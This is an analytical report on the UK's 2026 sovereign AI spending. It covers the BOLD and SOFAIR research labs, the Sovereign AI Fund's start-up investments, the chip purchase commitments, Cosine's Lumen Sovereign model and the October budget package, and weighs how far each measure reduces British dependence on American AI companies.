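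The second line of research is about AI that works with people, for instance as a "co-scientist" that proposes and tests hypotheses. One difficulty is that AI systems trained with copies of themselves pick up habits that other partners don't share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot talk each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies trained together may settle on the same 1-point lever and score the full point every time. If one of them is paired with a stranger who has settled on a 1-point lever at random, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. The researchers changed the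 training so that a system could not rely on arbitrary labels, and it learned to pick that lever.

Embodied learning concerns robots, which cannot practise a movement a million times without wearing out. Antoine Cully, who leads Imperial's part of BOLD, worked on this problem with colleagues in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). They had a six-legged robot build a large map of possible gaits in simulation. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried promising gaits from the map and found a way to walk again in under two minutes. BOLD wants robots to learn and adapt like this with little data and only their onboard computing power.

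BOLD also wants computing power equivalent to 5,000 H100 chips, from public and industrial sources. That is about 22 times its current government allowance and nearly as many chips as the whole of Isambard-AI has. Even at £1.70 per GPU hour, renting that many for a year would cost about £74 million, so the grant would run out in five months. The lab therefore depends on gifts in kind. Its partners include the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD and the British data-centre company Nscale. The University of Oxford wrote in *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* that AMD "will provide" computing resources, but AMD's Thomas Zacharia said only that the company was "exploring" this under a memorandum of understanding.

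### Independence enters the official language

In June officials themselves raised the theme of independence from American companies, which in March had come from the press. Narayan said that building the capability at home meant "reducing reliance on others". UKRI listed less dependence on large technology providers and distant data centres among the aims of the investment, and DSIT added economic and national security in the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*.

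The word "sovereign" came from the professors. Barber said that SOFAIR's open models would reduce dependence on a few providers and so boost "UK sovereignty". Foerster, who had ruled out a spending race, hoped that more efficient ways of learning would help secure the country's "sovereign capability in AI". Barber uses the term to mean the freedom to choose a supplier, whereas Foerster's meaning is closer to national expertise.

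The promised benefits also changed. In March DSIT had put hallucinations, memory and reasoning first, and Narayan had talked about building British values into AI. By June the main promised benefit was lower cost, and his statement did not mention values. The most likely explanation is that UKRI had let applicants set the research agenda, and the two winners had proposed cheaper and more open AI. Ministers were also promoting open-source AI more widely. Less than a fortnight earlier, Narayan had announced funding to give open-source developers access to computers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026).

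Journalists largely accepted the new account. Tech.eu's *UK government backs university AI labs with £60M to make AI cheaper* (2026) placed the labs in a wider push to rely less on American technology giants, and Neowin made the same point in its headline, *UK funds £60M AI labs to challenge US tech dominance*. Saran, in Computer Weekly, thought the government had recognised that it could not match big tech's cash and computing power and had chosen something more "grassroots-based". The point about resources is fair. "Grassroots-based" is an odd description of Oxford and UCL, but it does capture the hope that small organisations will be able to run what the labs produce.

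The trade magazine Business Matters took the most interest in who might use the technology. Young (2026), in *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper*, described an attempt to compete on ideas rather than spending, and argued that open models on modest hardware would help the small firms least able to pay six-figure computing bills. That is true of firms that want to run their own models, but many small firms pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot and would notice a difference only if someone turned the labs' work into a cheaper or better product.

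Most of the named researchers who commented had a stake in the labs. Mirella Lapata, whose university is a SOFAIR partner, welcomed the chance to rethink AI "from first principles", according to the University of Edinburgh. Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's director for strategy, called BOLD a once-in-a-decade opportunity, but EPSRC would soon have to decide whether to give it another £22 million. His superior at EPSRC, Charlotte Deane, is also a professor of statistics at Oxford. Academics commonly lead research councils in Britain, but neither Pandya nor Deane can count as an outside judge.

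Janet Bastiman, chief data scientist at Napier AI, which sells software for detecting financial crime, was one of the few outsiders to comment. She told FinTech Intel that making AI cheaper and faster is only valuable if it also becomes more dependable. A bank that checks transactions with a cheap model still has to pay people to investigate the model's false alarms.

### Open research and national control

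Both labs plan to give away their main results. BOLD intends to release its training software, benchmarks, evaluation data and model weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy of a model. A company in California could then use the weights as easily as a hospital in Cardiff. If either lab discovers a new training method, the Californian company may gain more from it, because methods that improve with scale are most useful to whoever has the most chips.

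The people can leave as well. UKRI wants both labs to produce spin-outs, companies that academics set up to sell their research, and a successful spin-out is an obvious target for a foreign buyer. The best-known British precedent is DeepMind, whose founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had met at UCL. Google bought it in January 2014, little more than three years after it was founded, for a reported £400 million. In 2019 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, bought Latent Logic, an Oxford spin-out that BOLD's Whiteson had co-founded. In 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, a UCL spin-out.

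After Google bought DeepMind, the company kept its headquarters in London and continued to hire and train researchers there, some of whom later founded British start-ups or returned to universities. Google also paid for work that no British investor was likely to fund on the same scale. But Alphabet now decides which of DeepMind's models to release, to whom and at what price, so the UK gave up control as most advocates of sovereign AI would define it.

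Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has allowed ministers to block or impose conditions on takeovers that threaten national security, a power they lacked in 2014. AI is one of the sectors the Act singles out. The power would not have kept Humanloop's staff from leaving, since they were free to take another job. Using it often would also make British start-ups less attractive to the investors they need.

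Advocates of open-source AI reply that one country can become less dependent without making another more so. If a British hospital runs a good model on its own computers, no supplier can switch it off or raise the price, and the hospital loses nothing if a French one has the same model. Public First's *Capability, control and growth* makes a version of this case for open-source AI in general, arguing that organisations can see how an open model works and adapt it over time, so that skills and decisions stay in the country. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* likewise presents openness as a way to keep some agency without spending public money on projects that are unlikely to succeed.

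Neither was writing about SOFAIR or BOLD. The institute wanted a rather different lab, a national centre that would adapt existing open models for health and science and build shared tools for government departments. Such a centre would be useful sooner and carry less risk. Although cheap at £60 million, SOFAIR and BOLD are much closer to the long shots the institute hoped to avoid.

The reply is convincing about models, but it proves less about these two labs than it seems to. British organisations can already download capable open models from foreign companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the labs would have to add something those models lack. They could do so with a model that runs well on a much cheaper machine, or one whose training data and code are open enough for others to rebuild it, since most companies that publish weights keep the data private. Open models also don't reduce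 the dependence on chips. Nvidia and AMD can readily support BOLD's open research because people who run open models still need chips.

Some measures could keep more of the benefit in the UK while leaving the research open. *Making the UK the Home of Open Source* (2026), by the open-technology campaign group OpenUK, proposes a national foundation to hold open-source projects and their intellectual property in the UK, as one of several steps to stop talent and innovation leaving. A foundation could maintain the labs' software after a grant ended or a founder moved to San Francisco. It could not stop foreign companies from using the software, because open-source licences let anyone use it.

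### The labs by December 2026

UKRI planned to assess both labs in autumn 2026 before releasing the remaining £44 million. There was no public sign of a result by early December, but EPSRC had originally aimed to decide by the start of February 2027, so a decision in the new year would be roughly on schedule.

The reviewers will have had little research to look at. BOLD was taking applications for up to 12 fellowships until 15 September, and it does not appear to have named any fellows. It also planned to recruit 18 doctoral students in its first phase, compared with UKRI's minimum of ten. SOFAIR was advertising postdoctoral posts and four-year doctoral places at UCL over the summer. Any paper from either team in the autumn would mostly report work begun before the grant, so the labs' publications cannot yet be used to judge what the money has added.

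The stage gate affects how BOLD hires its fellows. The lab wanted recognised authorities who would help run it and set their own research direction, but it offered them 12-month contracts at £65,336 to £84,663. Twelve fellows at the top of that range would cost about £1 million in salaries, which the first award can easily cover. Longer contracts, however, would have extended past BOLD's guaranteed funding. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a notice on the site of a European network of AI researchers, mentions possible extensions and higher grades for senior people. Its first example of an ideal candidate is someone who has spent a couple of years at a frontier lab and wants to "aim higher". That person would give up a permanent job, and probably most of their pay, for a year's work in a lab that might not get the rest of its grant.

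## The labs beside the UK's larger sovereign AI spending

SOFAIR and BOLD are a small part of what the UK government is spending to build up British AI. By October 2026 ministers had announced £560 million for a fund that invests in AI companies and £750 million for a new public supercomputer, including £400 million for specialised chips. Adding the labs' £60 million brings the total to about £1.37 billion, and the labs would get about 4% of it. Only £16 million of the labs' money is secure, and if only that is counted, their share is close to 1%.

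These percentages are rough because the programmes last different lengths of time and the labs also get free computing time. They also leave out £750 million for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh, which *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) lists as part of the same effort.

The table gives a rough idea of what each measure could do about dependence on American companies, and how soon.

| Measure | Public support | What it could give the UK | Earliest likely effect |
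|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI fund | £560 million | British suppliers, part-owned by the state | Already, for some products |
| New AIRR supercomputer | £750 million | Computing power under public control, perhaps on British-designed chips | 2030 |
| Cosine's Lumen Sovereign | 500,000 GPU hours | A model that banks and defence firms can run themselves | End of 2026, on Cosine's schedule |
| SOFAIR and BOLD | Up to £60 million | Open research and trained researchers | Around 2030 or later |

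### Shares in start-ups

Kendall launched the fund on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. One of its aims is to reduce reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants", according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. DSIT had not given this aim for the Fundamental AI Research Lab six weeks earlier.

The UK Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in young companies, as a venture capital firm does. Its website gives the usual investment as £1 million to £10 million. An investment committee chooses the companies without ministers' involvement. The fund can also offer a start-up as many as a million GPU hours on the AIRR and visa decisions within one working day. If the company is registered abroad, the fund can pay the legal fees for becoming a British company. Several start-ups that took computing time gave the fund first refusal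 on a later investment.

The fund's first investment was in Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chip work together. If the software succeeds, a data centre built around Nvidia's chips could add another maker's without starting again, giving the UK more choice of supplier. Callosum raised $100 million in August from investors including the fund (Dina, 2026, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*).

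In November the fund backed Fractile, which designs AI chips, and Agon, a defence company. How much it spent on either is unclear. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, summarising a Telegraph report, gives the fund's stake as "hundreds of millions of pounds". That is probably a mistake, because Fractile was raising about $700 million (a little over £500 million) from several new investors, and a stake of that size would have used up much of the fund's budget. Agon raised $70 million, but the state did not disclose its share, according to Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026).

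The fund's shares in a company do not guarantee that the company stays British. Unless the fund negotiates special rights, it cannot stop the other shareholders from selling to an American buyer, although it would receive part of the price.

Calum Chace, co-founder of the AI start-up Conscium, welcomed the fund in UKTN's *UK’s sovereign AI fund is needed to avoid Trump-era mayhem*. He thought uncertainty under the Trump administration was already encouraging founders to stay in the UK and Europe longer, and that the fund gave them another reason. But he wanted a joint European policy, because he did not think the UK could compete alone with the United States and China.

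Gregory Mostyn, chief executive of Wexler, told UKTN that the UK already had plenty of money for new companies but too little for those that later needed hundreds of millions, which had to look for it in America. Fractile's funding round supports his view, since a typical £10 million investment from the fund would cover only about 2% of it.

Others in the industry doubted that independence was the right goal. George Tziahanas of Archive360, a data management company, called sovereign AI investments "smart" in IT Brief UK's *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts* (2026). But he warned against trying to build a fully domestic supply chain, because it would be slow and might fall behind foreign products. He preferred to stay free to switch suppliers. Ministers had not proposed a fully domestic supply chain, so his warning was less of a disagreement with the government than it sounds.

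Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the consultancy Valliance, went further. He told IT Brief UK that British businesses' heavy reliance on American technology was "far from a bad thing", and that the government should concentrate on helping them get more from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He cited OpenAI's withdrawal from Stargate UK, a data-centre project, as evidence that the pursuit of independence was a distraction. The withdrawal could also support the opposite conclusion, since the UK had been counting on one foreign company that then pulled out.

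### A guaranteed buyer for new chips

On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced about £400 million for specialist AI chips. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) divides this into two purchases. The first is a £150 million advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it has been made, provided that it meets an agreed standard. A start-up can show that promise to investors when it needs money to finish the design. The other £250 million will buy further specialised hardware, all of it for the new £750 million supercomputer.

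The first purchase is for inference chips, which run models that are already trained. They can be cheaper and use less energy than general-purpose chips, but most developers could not train a large model on them. BOLD might be an exception, because evolution strategies consist mostly of running copies of a model, which is close to what these chips do.

The chips will reduce dependence slowly and only partly. The supercomputer is due to start in 2030, according to Hazell. British companies may design some of its chips, but a foreign factory will almost certainly make them. Kendall acknowledged in the plan's foreword that the UK would not try to reproduce every part of the supply chain. A British design could still give the country some bargaining power, especially if foreign data centres came to rely on it.

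Hazell thought Fractile was among the firms that could benefit from the £150 million commitment. The fund has invested in Fractile, so the state could be both its shareholder and its customer. That would help Fractile grow, but officials choosing between British chips would have an interest in one bidder's success.

### Cosine's national model

The government's support for Cosine, a London start-up founded in 2022, is the measure closest to what newspapers imagined when they called the Fundamental AI Research Lab a rival to OpenAI. Cosine makes AI tools that write code for defence companies and other customers with secret or sensitive data. In April the government awarded it 500,000 GPU hours, and in June Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, a model it would build from scratch and train entirely on Isambard-AI.

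Eleven large organisations, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, agreed to help shape the model, but their memoranda of understanding do not commit them to buy anything, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. The article also calls the end-of-2026 target "a formidable task". Vodafone's business arm joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*.

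Cosine has very little computing power for the job. Its 500,000 GPU hours are less than a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train V3 and a sixth of what BOLD has for its first 18 months. On the assumptions used earlier for the labs, Cosine's allocation would cover one training run of a model with about 77 billion parameters, with no hours left for experiments or a second attempt. A design that activates only part of the model for each word would allow a larger model to be trained in the same hours. Cosine may also be able to ask for more, since the fund's limit is a million hours.

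Staff costs are another constraint. Cosine had raised only $8 million by June, according to The Next Web. That would pay for about 13 people for a year at Epoch AI's estimate of the average cost of an OpenAI employee. Cosine's staff may well cost less, but the company will probably need more investors. The fund has an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026).

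Thomson, a model that Thomson Reuters developed for $40 million with help from Imperial College London, is a more encouraging precedent. Silverman says in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, which Imperial published, that it rivals the big general-purpose models. It cost five times what Cosine had raised, and about the same as the most that SOFAIR or BOLD can expect. Thomson Reuters already had a large business serving lawyers and accountants.

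Cosine's Lumen Sovereign may not need to match the best American models. Cosine's coding tools handle COBOL, Fortran and Ada, old programming languages that British banks and defence systems still use and that many AI tools handle badly. Some of its customers cannot legally send their data to a model hosted by a foreign company. Their alternative to Lumen Sovereign is an open model they can run on their own computers, which is easier to beat.

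Days after Cosine announced its coalition, a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer worldwide. This unexpectedly strengthened Cosine's case. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, called it "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". Anthropic had released newer Fable models by the autumn, but the episode weakens Nseir's argument, made two months before the order, that relying on American suppliers is nothing to worry about.

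The episode also shows why dependence on models is more urgent than dependence on chips. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, so Tech.eu's report that Cosine could build its model with no foreign dependency at any stage is untrue of the hardware. But if the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, the ones already in Bristol would keep working. The UK would have years to find replacements, whereas Anthropic's customers lost their models overnight.

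For many organisations, using open models is a quicker form of protection than waiting for a new national model. Doubleword, another start-up that received computing time through the fund, runs open models on Isambard-AI, including one from Nvidia, which could not switch off that copy. Doubleword does this for 90% to 95% less than other leading providers charge, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*.

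### Public money and private pledges abroad

In September, technology executives asked the government for £20 billion for sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is about 36 times the size of the fund and more than 300 times what the two labs could receive.

Foreign programmes can make the British sums look small too, but many of the largest figures include private money. The law firm CMS said the £500 million fund "may look restrained" beside the European Union's InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. That total combines public and private funding, according to CMS's *From strategy to spend* (2026). Canada is a better comparison because its figure is a government commitment. It has set aside nearly C$1 billion (roughly £500 million) for AI computing and commercialisation, about the same as the UK fund.

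President Emmanuel Macron announced France's often-quoted €109 billion (about £90 billion) in February 2025 as private investment, mostly for data centres. Much of it was to come from abroad, including from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. The nearest British equivalent is the £28 billion of private investment that the UK government lists for its AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. France's total is far larger, but neither figure measures state spending, and a data centre with foreign owners gives a country less control than one it owns.

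The UK's announcements sometimes combine public and private money. The £1.1 billion in the hardware plan includes private investment. Hazell counted more than £4 billion of announcements around London Tech Week, but most of that was corporate pledges, including up to £2 billion over five years from the American chip designer AMD.

### The October package

By October the politicians who had launched most of these measures had left office. When Burnham succeeded Starmer in July, John Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as chancellor and Kendall left the government. Narayan stayed on and became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026).

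The breakup of DSIT also separated the labs from the rest of AI policy. UKRI now answers to the business department, under Jonathan Reynolds, while AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also announced the fund's November investments. Coordinating the labs and the fund will therefore take more effort, for example if a discovery at SOFAIR leads to a company the fund might support.

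The new ministers faced pressure to do more. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, said the country needed its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Narayan was also warned that Britain could become a "high value AI customer" instead of developing its own technology (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

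Healey announced his plans on 24 October, four days before the Budget. They included another £60 million for the fund, the same amount that SOFAIR and BOLD can expect between them over the whole programme. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) calculated from the listed items that four security programmes would receive £415 million of the £621 million package. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget brought the total to more than £700 million, including £40 million for a unit to deal with AI systems that escape their controls. The government had first offered the Fundamental AI Research Lab the same amount over six years. Nseir welcomed the focus on safety but said businesses needed clearer guidance.

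The government also promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million between them, twice the public funding, but none of it in cash. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The credits will probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because developers charge customers more than it costs to run a model.

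### Whether the partnerships undercut sovereignty

In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury wrote that backing British firms and researchers would "make sure the UK isn’t reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". The same announcement presented the American companies' contribution to the biosecurity lab as a vote of confidence in the UK. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a laboratory that gets most of its announced support as credits for American models is reliant on technology from elsewhere.

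Narayan's own statement was more careful. He wrote that Britain could not risk relying "entirely" on technology built overseas, which allows for some reliance. This fits his earlier remarks. In January he had listed access to the world's best models among the government's aims, and at London Tech Week, according to Hazell, he described sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices. Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, said at the same event that he wanted the UK to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. The hardware plan also rules out isolation. Most of the people who made the policy had never intended to cut Britain off from overseas technology, although some of their press releases gave that impression.

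The UK also has practical reasons to accept the help. A lab that looks for new diseases should use the best models available, because detecting an outbreak early matters more than using a British model. The companies may also need something from the UK. The UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory will take part, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily get those organisations' knowledge of dangerous diseases elsewhere. That could give the UK some of the leverage that Narayan wants.

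But leverage over a company doesn't help much if the company's own government intervenes. The June order barred all foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, so a similar order could cut off the biosecurity lab's scientists even if Anthropic wanted to keep working with them. The lab also has no published deadline for working without the credits. If its researchers build their methods around one company's model, switching will become harder every year.

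The lab could limit that risk by regularly checking that its most important work can run on an open model or another supplier's. Basecamp Research, a London company, will share its AI models for biology, which gives the lab a start. Unless the lab keeps such an alternative ready, the UK will have added to the dependence the Treasury promised to cut.
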